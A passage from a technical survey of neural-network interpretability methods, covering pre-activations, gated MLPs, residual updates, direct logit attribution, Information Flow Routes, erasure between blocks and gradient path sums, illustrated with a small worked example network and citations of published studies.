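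Inhibition can be central to a model's behavior. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoder units in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent "can't answer". Units representing familiar people and things suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" units were off. However, the paper's attribution graphs, which divide pre-activations among sources, show only active units by default.

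Ameisen and colleagues found these units by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and focusing on units that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the analyst already has a suitable contrast in mind. Without one, the search is much harder because tens of millions of units are inactive. For that case, the researchers suggest looking for units that a single ablation would switch on.

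A negative value alone is weak evidence of inhibition. Longon found that in many ResNet18 channels where the block overwrites its input, the residual update was negative for the incoming feature's preferred image. This is consistent with erasure, but many channels that let the input through also had negative updates. On natural images, overwriting channels showed a more consistent decrease in the update as the input rose than the other channels did, but only in one of the three blocks tested this way.

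### Feature visualization at a closed ReLU

Feature visualization adjusts an image step by step to increase a chosen unit's value, using the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. If the unit's pre-activation is negative, its ReLU outputs 0, and small changes to the image leave the output at 0. The gradient is then zero, so it doesn't indicate how to change the pixels.

Longon ran into this problem because a ResNet18 block ends with a ReLU. To solve it, Longon inserted an identity layer, which outputs its input unchanged, between the addition and the final ReLU and optimized the value there. The study also excludes the network's first block because its input comes from a pooling layer where zero gradients were common.

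The small network shows why it helps to read the pre-activation. At the starting state (4, 1), block B's hidden activation has zero gradient with respect to both p and q. Its pre-activation has a gradient of 2 with respect to p, through block A, and 1 with respect to q. Adding half of this gradient to the state gives (5, 1.5), which raises the pre-activation to 0.5 and makes the unit active.

This bypasses only the chosen unit's own ReLU. If p started at 2, block A would also be closed, so the gradient of block B's pre-activation with respect to p would be zero.

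The same obstacle affects training. In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, for one example, as the gradient with respect to the unit's pre-activation times the input that the weight multiplies. When the unit's ReLU is closed, the first factor is zero, so that example does not change the weight.

### Smooth nonlinearities

GELU and SiLU let some of a negative pre-activation through. SiLU computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is −0.24 at z = −2. If block B used SiLU while the other blocks kept ReLU, it would add (0, −0.72) and lower the output from 3 to 2.28.

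With SiLU, a more negative pre-activation z does not necessarily have a stronger effect. The function reaches its lowest value, −0.28, near z = −1.28 and rises back toward zero as z decreases further, so pre-activations of −0.5 and −2.5 both give an activation of about −0.19. An analyst who reads only the hidden activation can't tell the two apart.

Researchers have often described a unit by the inputs that give it large positive values and treated its negative side as inactive, a habit from ReLU networks. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in three language models in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. In each MLP block, they chose the roughly 1% of units whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero.

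Accuracy on two sets of grammar tests fell sharply, more so in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B than in Qwen3 8B. Altering randomly chosen units in the same way had much less effect. Kong and colleagues had to alter roughly 50% of units in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen to raise perplexity by as much when they chose the most bell-shaped units.

In Llama, the larger control group left grammar largely intact but raised the error on eight other benchmarks by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the original 1%. General damage to the model therefore doesn't explain the loss of grammar.

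Negative pre-activations can be useful, as in one unit of the smaller model Pythia 1.4B. Kong and colleagues looked for similar inputs to which the unit gave very different pre-activations. Most of the top pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both values were negative, and GELU brought the more negative one close to zero while leaving the other visibly below it. The sign would not have separated these words, so Göring and colleagues' finding in image classifiers doesn't hold for every unit in a language model.

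### Gated MLPs

In a gated MLP, "before the nonlinearity" can refer to two values. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the hidden activation of a SwiGLU unit as

h = Swish(z_gate) · z_in

Both z_gate and z_in are weighted sums of the same normalized state, each with its own weights, but only z_gate passes through the nonlinearity, SiLU (also called Swish). Kong and colleagues changed the gate value in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The term "up projection" can be confusing because it refers to the matrix that produces the value before the nonlinearity in Pythia but the value that bypasses it in Llama.

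Neither value determines the sign of the result by itself:

| z_gate | z_in | h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 |

The same unit can therefore add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. Gerstner and Schütze note that a slightly negative gate reverses the usual direction, and they found cases where treating Swish as a ReLU would miss this reversal. Because the gate multiplies z_in, even a gate value of −0.27 can produce a large h if z_in is large.

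The sums z_gate and z_in can each be divided exactly among their sources, but their product h can't. Suppose one source supplies all of z_gate = 3 and another supplies all of z_in = 2. An analyst who holds z_gate fixed will attribute all of h to the second source, while one who holds z_in fixed will attribute it all to the first. Removing either source makes h zero, so dividing the credit between them requires another rule.

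The size of a pre-activation, even a large positive one, means little unless you know the function that follows it. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) introduces a gate that peaks near z_gate = 0.88 and falls beyond it. Language models trained with this gate progressed much like SwiGLU models, although their pre-activations still went past the peak, where they contributed much less. But suppressing large positive gate values in models already trained with SwiGLU made them worse. The models seem to adapt to their gate during training.

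### The information bottleneck dispute

The nonlinearity was also central to a disagreement about whether networks discard information during training. According to information bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest of the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins to estimate the mutual information of each layer with the input and with the label.

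Both estimates rose early in training. The estimate for the input then fell, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted as compression that helps the network generalize.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with ReLU units. The hidden layers did not show the same compression, although the networks could generalize about as well. Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to saturation. As the weights grow during training, tanh pushes more outputs close to −1 or 1, where they fall into the same bins.

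A single unit is enough to produce the effect. Give it four equally likely inputs, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one weight:

| Weight | Pre-activations | tanh outputs | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.38 | 2 bits |
| 20 | 2 to 8 | 0.96 to nearly 1 | 0 bits |

The estimate rises and then falls as the weight grows, but no information is lost, because the four tanh outputs are distinct from one another in every row. With a weight of 20, bins of the same width would still give 2 bits if applied to the pre-activations or to the outputs of a ReLU.

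Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the quantity meaningful by adding a small amount of random noise to each unit's output, so that nearby states overlap and information can be lost. They observed compression in some of these networks when the states of inputs from the same class moved closer together. They concluded that the binned estimates from noiseless networks had been measuring this clustering.

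Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) weakened the claim that compression requires saturation. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, they fitted the bins to the range of each network's activity and found compression with unsaturated units as well. The amount of compression varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

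In *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) trained networks whose values could take only a limited number of levels, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. Saturation can cause a real loss of information in such a network, because the network itself does the rounding that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied only when measuring.

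## Residual updates: what a block adds

A block's output combines what the block computed with what it only passed along. The residual update, f(x), is the computed part. If we trace flow through updates, a block counts as carrying information when it adds something to the stream. In the small network, block A adds (0, 2), block C adds (7, 0), and block B adds nothing.

### The additive decomposition

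When nothing follows the addition, the final state is the input embedding plus every update. If the output is a weighted sum of that state, with weights u, it splits among these terms just as a pre-activation does:

y = u·x₀ + u·f₁ + u·f₂ + … + u·fₙ

The small network has u = (0, 1). Its starting state contributes 1 to the output, block A contributes 2 and the other blocks contribute 0, so y = 3.

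A block's update can be split into smaller terms. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update of a transformer layer as the sum of one vector per attention head and one from the MLP, and the MLP's vector is itself a sum over hidden units.

The decomposition is exact, but it describes a single run. Later updates depend on earlier ones, so deleting a term doesn't show what the network would do without that block. When p starts at 6 instead of 4, the output of 13 consists of 1 from the start, 6 from A and 6 from B. Removing B lowers the output by 6, as its term suggests, but removing A lowers it by 12, because B closes again and adds nothing.

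Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured this kind of dependence in image classifiers. They ran ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, with all 256 combinations of residual branches switched on or off. If each partial network were a separate contribution, the partial networks' outputs should add up to the full network's output. The sum of these outputs was about 79 times too large, and their average agreed with the full network's top class on only 0.6% of images.

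Interaction terms, one for each group of blocks, do add up. A group's term is the effect of having the whole group on, minus the terms for its smaller subgroups. For two blocks, this is the output with both on, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For blocks A and B with p = 6, it is 13 − 7 − 1 + 1 = 6. The 6 that the additive decomposition gives to B therefore belongs to A and B jointly.

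The total squared size of these terms peaked at groups of five of the eight blocks in ResNet-18 and ten of the sixteen in ResNet-34. This partly reflects the number of possible groups, since eight blocks form 56 groups of five but only eight groups of one. Switching off most of a network also puts it in states that did not occur in training. Still, these results make it hard to treat each block's update as independent of the rest.

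### Skipping and overwriting in ResNets

The decomposition can fail in a BasicBlock, which applies a ReLU after the addition. In the earlier example, where x is 2 and f(x) is −5, the ReLU outputs 0. It would also output 0 for an update of −2 or −50, so an analyst who wants f(x) has to record it before the addition. If the next block adds 4, the state becomes 4, but the starting value and the two updates add up to 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. The difference of 3 comes from the first block's ReLU, which raised −3 to 0.

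Longon's comparison of a channel's responses to two artificial images avoids the subtraction. The result is called the mix ratio:

M = O(X_I) / O(X_B)

Here O is the channel's final output, X_I is the image optimized for the skip connection's value, and X_B is the image optimized for the block's update. If the output is 6 for X_I and 4 for X_B, M is 1.5. A ratio near 1, between the extremes of skipping and overwriting, means the channel mixes the two features and responds to either. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and also assigned 5 to channels where the block's value was negative.

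In the blocks where the ratios varied widely, channels that passed the input through had smaller weights in the second convolution and batch normalization. The network seems to preserve a feature mostly by keeping the update small. Many mixing channels combined a small version of a pattern from the input with a larger version from the block, so the output responded to the pattern at both sizes. Longon cautions that the criteria for finding such channels probably produced false positives.

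### Size, direction and projection

Knowing that a block added a vector still leaves the question of how much that vector matters. The simplest measure is its length relative to the stream, ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖. A second measure is the cosine of the angle between the update and the stream, which shows whether the block pushes the state further in the direction it already has. The third, direct logit attribution, projects the update onto the direction that the output reads. The small network gives these values:

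| Block | Update | Relative size | Cosine with the stream | Projection on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 2 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| C | (7, 0) | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0 |

Block C is far ahead on the first two measures, but only block A's update reaches the output.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, interpret a cosine near zero between the update and the state as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They caution that this interpretation may not fully apply to real models, which probably store many features in overlapping directions, and that the cosine doesn't reveal a new feature when the same update also erases or strengthens an old one. Opposite changes can also cancel in the cosine. If the state is (3, 3) and the update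 is (−3, 3), the block erases the first feature, p, and doubles the second, q, but the cosine is 0.

Direct logit attribution takes its name from the logit, the score that a language model gives each possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write a component's contribution to the logit of token t as

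c · [(w/σ) ⊙ (U_t − Ū)]

where c is the component's update with its mean subtracted, w is the final normalization's learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The scale σ keeps its value from the run. U_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t, and Ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any boost that all tokens share, because such a boost would leave the probabilities unchanged. To study a choice between two tokens, an analyst uses the difference between their two vectors instead.

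Of the three measures, only direct logit attribution depends on which output the analyst chooses. It also counts only the direct path from the update to the output. With p = 6, block A's projection is 6, and the further 6 that A causes through block B is credited to B.

### Update sizes across depth

Csordás and colleagues measured the size and direction of the updates in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. The updates were a fairly steady fraction of the stream in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and grew again in the last few layers. The cosine between the updates and the stream changed at about the same depth. It was briefly positive near the start, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and then became positive.

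Some decline is expected. At the start of training, normalization gives every block's update about the same length, while the stream grows as updates accumulate. If the updates are at right angles to one another, the stream's length after n updates grows with √n, so the next update is about 1/√n as long as the stream. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes penalize large weights. These effects would produce a gradual decline, so the sharp drop in the middle needs another explanation.

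Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction for the current token. The small updates in these layers still matter, since skipping late layers affected that prediction about as much as skipping early ones.

Work on whole states can make late layers look even less useful than work on updates does. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compute a single number for how many distinct states a model passes through. With L layers and an average similarity ρ(k) between states that are k layers apart, the effective depth is

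D = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. D equals L if the states are all unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

Suppose every block writes an equally large update that is unrelated to the others. The state after block 32 then contains all 30 updates from the state after block 30, and the similarity between the two states, on the measure that Gahtan and colleagues use, is 30/32, or 0.94. Applying this to every pair of layers gives an effective depth of D = 2L/(L + 1) for a model with L layers, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 at any depth. Accumulation alone could therefore produce an effective depth below two even when every block does something different, so such a value doesn't mean that a model wastes its layers.

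Fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested were 20–44% below this reference value. Correlations between the updates largely explained the gap, while the starting state and differences in update size did not. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, was above the reference until the researchers scaled each token's state to length one, which suggests that a few very large states had distorted the original figure.

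Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that in a model trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, about three quarters of what a layer added was a fixed linear function of the state it received, whatever token the model was about to predict. Much of an update's size may therefore reflect routine maintenance of the stream, which is another reason to be careful with large updates.

### From attention weights to vector norms

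The measures so far treat each position's stream separately, but a pathway in a language model also has to show which tokens the information came from. The earliest widely used answer relied on attention weights alone. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, replaces each layer's matrix of attention weights W with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

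where the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each input token's share in a later state.

For example, if the second of two tokens puts an attention weight of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on itself in each of two layers, its row in A is (0.3, 0.7) in both layers. The first token can't attend to the second, so its row is (1, 0). After two layers, the first token's share of the second token's state is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

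Rollout gives the skip connection half of the flow, whatever the size of the attention update, and leaves out the MLP blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but states that "information flow" there refers only to what the product of matrices describes, not to how the hidden states change.

A high attention weight adds little to the output if the vector it multiplies is tiny. Norm-based analysis, introduced in 2020, measures the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. An attention weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.5. A 2021 extension included the skip connection and normalization around the attention block.

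*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) extended it again to MLP (feed-forward) blocks. An MLP doesn't move information between positions, but the state it receives already mixes several tokens, and the MLP can change their proportions. The nonlinearity makes these proportions hard to trace. If one token contributes 3 to a ReLU unit's pre-activation and another contributes −1, the unit outputs 2, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0. The paper used integrated gradients, which multiplies each contribution by the gradient averaged along a path from zero to the actual values. This assigns 3 and −1 to the two tokens, which add up to the output.

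Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, and to GPT-2 and OPT. The MLPs changed which tokens contributed most, but the skip connection and the next normalization undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector on the skip connection was more than twice as long as the MLP's update, so the sum stayed close to the old state. The normalization weakened the effect further. The MLP changed the contributions mainly through a few dimensions with very large values, and the normalization's learned weights tended to shrink those dimensions. When they ignored the 1% of dimensions with the lowest weights, the average change due to the MLP fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, on a scale where 0 means that the ranking of contributions stayed the same.

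They suggest that some of this processing is redundant. That inference is weaker for GPT-2 than for BERT because GPT-2's normalization is on the branch into the next attention block. It shrinks what that block receives but leaves the full update in the residual stream for later blocks.

Length also doesn't reflect direction, so an update that opposes the final sum counts as much as an equally long one that supports it. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) replaced length with a measure of how close each vector is to the sum.

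### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses this closeness measure to extract a pathway for a single prediction. Its graph has two nodes per layer at every token position, one for the state after attention and one for the state after the MLP. The state after the MLP has two incoming edges, the skip connection and the MLP's update, both from the state after attention at the same position. The state after attention has a skip edge from the previous layer, plus edges through the attention heads from its own position and every earlier one.

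Because an attention block combines several positions into one update, the method has to split that update by source. It keeps the attention weights and the normalization scale at their values from the run, so the update at position i becomes a plain sum over heads h and source positions j:

Attention(i) = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ · xⱼ L Wʰ_V Wʰ_O

αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight, L is the normalization written as a linear operation, and the last two matrices are the head's value and output weights. Each term is a vector that travels from one position through one head.

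Every node is now a sum of incoming vectors, y = z₁ + … + zₘ. The importance of each vector depends on its distance from the sum in the L1 norm:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

For attention, Ferrando and Voita add up the importances of all the heads that connect the same two positions.

The search starts from the final state at the position that makes the prediction. It computes the importance of each incoming edge and keeps the edges whose importance is above a threshold τ. It then repeats this step at the nodes those edges come from, until no nodes remain. The procedure needs one forward pass.

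In the small network, the search starts at (11, 3), whose L1 norm is 14. The skip connection supplies (4, 3), which is at a distance of 7 from the sum, so its proximity is 14 − 7 = 7. Block C supplies (7, 0), also at a distance of 7, so each edge gets 1/2. At the node below, block B's update is zero, so the skip connection gets everything. At block A's node, the sum is (4, 3), with a norm of 7. The skip connection supplies (4, 1), at a distance of 2, so its proximity is 5. Block A supplies (0, 2), at a distance of 5, so its proximity is 2. The skip connection gets 5/7 and block A gets 2/7.

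With any threshold below 2/7, the recovered pathway contains blocks A and C. Block C gets the larger share, although y does not depend on what C adds. The calculation does not use y, so it would give the same result if the output were p.

The threshold also applies to each edge separately. A chain of five edges, each with an importance of 0.05, would pass a threshold of 0.04, though the product of their importances is about 0.0000003.

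Ferrando and Voita tested the method on two tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits in GPT-2 small by patching. In one, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The extracted pathways consisted largely of attention heads in the known circuit, but also included several heads outside it that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, a kind of contrast that patching had used from the start.

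In the greater-than task, the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. The original patching study contrasted these prompts with ones whose starting year ended in 01. In the extracted pathways, the same heads were important for both kinds of prompt, which makes sense if the model still has to avoid giving 1700 as the end year of a war that began in 1701. When the starting year ended in 00, the heads that specialize in the comparison became less important.

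Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, because its result depends on the choice of template. The result does depend on that choice, but without a contrast the method can't separate the heads that perform the task from those that help with any sentence.

Speed is a clearer advantage. The method took 5 seconds on 50 indirect-object examples, while the published time for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching, is 8 minutes. The method also works on ordinary text, and Ferrando and Voita applied it to 1,000 web sentences in Llama 2 7B. Heads that take information from the previous token were among the most important in their layers, and some heads that were very important for addition hardly mattered for general text.

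At the first period in a text, nearly all updates had an importance close to zero, except in the first and last few layers. The formula would give this result if an early block had written massive activations there, because any later update would be small compared with the stream. Ferrando and Voita found that this position played much the same role for later tokens as the marker at the beginning of a text, so the model can still use a position whose pathway runs almost entirely through the skip connection.

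*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used Information Flow Routes alongside path patching, which patches individual connections, to compare English and Chinese in multilingual models. The researchers needed a method that works without paired sentences because Chinese verbs don't mark the past tense, which left no matching pair to patch between. In BLOOM-560M, how often each head appeared in the pathways correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the indirect-object task, and at 0.48 between that task and an English past-tense task. Path patching supported the conclusion that the two languages share a circuit. Zhang and colleagues also noted that Information Flow Routes tended to find larger circuits with more generic components.

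Chen and colleagues tested whether the scores from Information Flow Routes depend on which answer is being explained. On prompts with three different names, the method gave one name 7.2% of the credit for predicting itself and the same 7.2% for predicting another name. A gradient-based method gave 54.5% and −4.3%. But when Chen and colleagues deleted input tokens in order of score, Information Flow Routes did almost as well as their proposed method and far better than a random order. It can identify tokens that the prediction needs without showing which answer each one favors. Gradient-based path searches, such as one for BERT, do depend on the chosen output.

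### Erasure and cancellation

The most serious objection to counting updates as flow is that a later block can remove what an earlier one wrote. Suppose the small network has a fourth block, D, with z = q − 1, which adds (0, −1) per unit of h. Starting from (11, 3), it computes z = 2 and adds (0, −2), so the final state is (11, 1) and y = 1. Direct logit attribution gives block A a large contribution, +2, and block D −2. But removing block A would have no effect on the output, because q would stay at 1 and D would add nothing, leaving y at 1.

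Information Flow Routes handles this case worse. Block D's update points away from the sum, and its distance from the sum (14) is greater than the sum's norm (12), so its proximity is zero. The pathway therefore leaves out block D but keeps block A, even though D removed A's contribution.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found the same pattern in GELU-4L, a trained four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a vector b remains in the stream a with the projection ratio, a·b/‖b‖². For the output of one first-layer attention head, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream and stayed there until the third layer's attention block brought it close to 0. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output in the median case.

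To check that the later heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues deleted its output from the values those heads read. The ratio after the third layer's attention block rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's output.

They also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution gave the first head a substantial role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the head appeared to favor "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution to "bottom" hardly changed, so that contribution couldn't have depended on the sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the other heads they tested.

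This is one head in one small model. A head whose output is later erased can still be useful, because other blocks can use that output before it disappears. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects. Larger models show related behavior. The late blocks of Qwen3 8B cancel the massive activations that an early block writes, and the negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B are consistent with widespread erasure.

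Oskin reports that cancellation also changes how many components a prediction seems to involve. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median total of seven times the net contribution in its favor. It takes between 3,000 and 200,000 of the largest individual MLP units and attention channels to make up most of the total absolute contribution to a prediction, but only dozens to account for most of the net contribution. In Oskin's main model, 53 components account for 90% of the net contribution.

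Some of that reduction is arithmetic. If the opposing contributions are seven times the net, the supporting ones must be eight times the net, so the largest few can add up to 90% of the net while most of the supporting contributions are left out. An intervention gives better evidence that a few components are enough. Oskin kept a small number of MLP units and attention channels at the predicting position, set all the others there to zero, and let the kept ones recompute. Eight components were typically enough to produce the same token, while eight random ones never produced it in 115 predictions.

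Cancellation also makes it hard to trace credit backward. If two contributions are +10 and −9, dividing each by their sum of 1 gives shares of 10 and −9, and repeating this over many layers can produce enormous scores. Chen and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum divisor of 80% of the summed absolute values, which is 15.2 here, so the shares become 0.66 and −0.59. The scores stay stable, but some of the credit disappears whenever contributions nearly cancel.

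Even with signed scores, Chen and colleagues found that some components with large contributions had little to do with the task. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components scored high on indirect-object prompts and also on prompts where no name repeated. Heads in the known circuit appeared much less often on the second set of prompts. The two groups could be separated only by comparing the two sets, and Chen and colleagues had no suitable second set for the greater-than task.

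## Gradients: what the output is sensitive to

If we define flow as sensitivity, a component carries information to the extent that a small change in its value would change the output. A block can add a large update that never reaches the output or that a later block erases. The block would look important in both cases if we looked only at its update. A gradient accounts for both cases because we calculate it backward from the chosen output through every later block.

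The gradient of an output y with respect to an internal value s, written ∂y/∂s, includes every effect s has on y through later steps. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes this gradient for every internal value in one backward pass. During training, y is the loss, but interpretability researchers more often choose a logit or the difference between two logits.

When nothing follows the addition, the residual update and the block output have the same gradient, because a small change to f(x) changes x + f(x) by the same amount. Where the analyst takes the gradient matters much more inside a block.

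### Gradients in the small network

At the starting state (4, 1), the three units have these gradients:

| Block | Hidden activation h | Gradient of y with respect to h | Slope of the ReLU | Gradient of y with respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit of h in block A adds 2 to q, and nothing later changes q, so the gradient is 2. Block B is silent, but each unit of its h would add 3, so it has the largest gradient, 3. Block C writes only to p, so its gradient is 0.

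The last column follows from the rule that the gradient with respect to a pre-activation is the gradient with respect to the activation, multiplied by the slope of the nonlinearity. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) uses this rule as the first of two steps in backpropagation. A ReLU's slope is 1 above zero and 0 below it, so block B's gradient drops from 3 to 0.

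The gradient with respect to the activation h shows how the output would respond to the unit if it fired. This could help an analyst look for dormant components, but it doesn't show whether any input could activate them. The gradient with respect to the pre-activation z shows how a small change would affect the output now. For block B this gradient is zero, because the pre-activation would have to rise by 2 before the block added anything.

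Neither gradient predicts the effect of a large change. The gradient of y with respect to the starting value of p is 2, so raising p from 4 to 6 should raise y from 3 to 7. Instead y rises to 13, because block B becomes active once p passes 5. At p = 5, where block B's pre-activation is 0, the gradient is undefined because y changes at a rate of 2 just below that point and 8 just above it. Boughammoura's theory excludes such points by assuming a smooth nonlinearity, and software assigns a slope there.

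Comparing gradients across units is also unreliable because the scale of a hidden activation is arbitrary. Suppose block B computed z = 10q − 50 and added (0, 0.3) per unit of h instead of (0, 3). It would add the same update for every input, but the gradient with respect to h would be 0.3, and block A would rank first. Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes this dependence on scale.

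### The sum over paths

A skip connection gives the gradient two ways past each block. If a block computes x + f(x), the derivative of its output with respect to its input is I + J. Here I is the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f, called its Jacobian. For two blocks in a row, with g for the gradient at the final state, the gradient at the start is

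g(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = g + gJ₁ + gJ₂ + gJ₂J₁

The four terms correspond to four paths. One skips both blocks, two pass through a single block, and one passes through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network with L blocks has 2^L of them, and the gradient is the sum of their contributions.

The small network has three blocks and therefore eight paths. The table gives each path's contribution to the gradient with respect to the starting values of p and q.

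| Path | Starting at p = 4 | Starting at p = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Skips every block | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Crosses A only | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Crosses B only | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Crosses A and B | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Four paths that cross C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | (2, 1) | (8, 4) |

The sum is exact, but the paths aren't independent, because each Jacobian depends on the state that reaches its block in the full run. For example, the path across B alone has a gradient at p = 6 only because block A has pushed q above 5. The formula also splits only the gradient. Yan and colleagues' experiment with partial versions of ResNet-18 showed that a similar split of the output fails badly.

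*Accelerated Training Through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (Fagnou, Caillon et al., 2025) proves the path sum for a wider range of designs, including ResNets with a ReLU after the addition. That ReLU's slope multiplies the gradient through both the skip connection and the residual branch, so when the slope is zero, no gradient passes through either.

The path sum also shows how erasure affects gradients. Block D, the eraser added to the small network earlier, computes z = q − 1 and subtracts one unit of q per unit of h. A change in q passes through the skip connection with a factor of 1 and through block D with a factor of −1. The two cancel, so the gradient with respect to block A's activation is 0. This matches the effect of removing block A, whereas direct logit attribution gave block A a contribution of 2.

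### Path length in deep networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) popularized the path sum in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. Each path either crosses or skips each block, so the number of blocks crossed follows a binomial distribution centered on 27 blocks, or about 55 layers. More than 95% of paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks.

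To measure how much gradient the paths carry, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through the residual branch in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k and found that the norm of the gradient reaching the input fell roughly exponentially as k rose.

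They then multiplied the average gradient length for paths that cross k blocks by the number of such paths. Almost all of the total came from paths across 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of the paths. Longer paths are far more numerous, but each carries too little gradient for them to add much to the total.

This calculation adds up the magnitudes of the path gradients and ignores their directions. In the example with block D, the two paths have gradients of 1 and −1, so the magnitudes add up to 2 although the total gradient is 0. The result therefore shows where individual path gradients are large, but not how much paths of each length contribute to the total gradient after cancellation.

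Veit and colleagues also retrained the network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which centers the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not significant. But this procedure also shortens the forward pass, so it doesn't test the effect of the gradient alone.

Their deletion experiments are consistent with this. Removing any one layer from VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing a block from the ResNet usually made little difference. Deleting ten of the ResNet's 54 blocks leaves about a third of the paths that cross five blocks, but only about one in 2,800 of those that cross 27. The ResNet's error rose modestly after ten deletions and much more after twenty.

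Fagnou and colleagues tested short gradient paths more directly. They kept the forward pass intact but trained each block using only the gradient from paths that cross at most k later blocks. A 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks needed only k = 4 to match ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Of the 18 quadrillion paths between the input and the output, about 340,000 cross four or fewer blocks. With k = 0, where the gradient reaches each block only through skip connections, accuracy was still around 85%.

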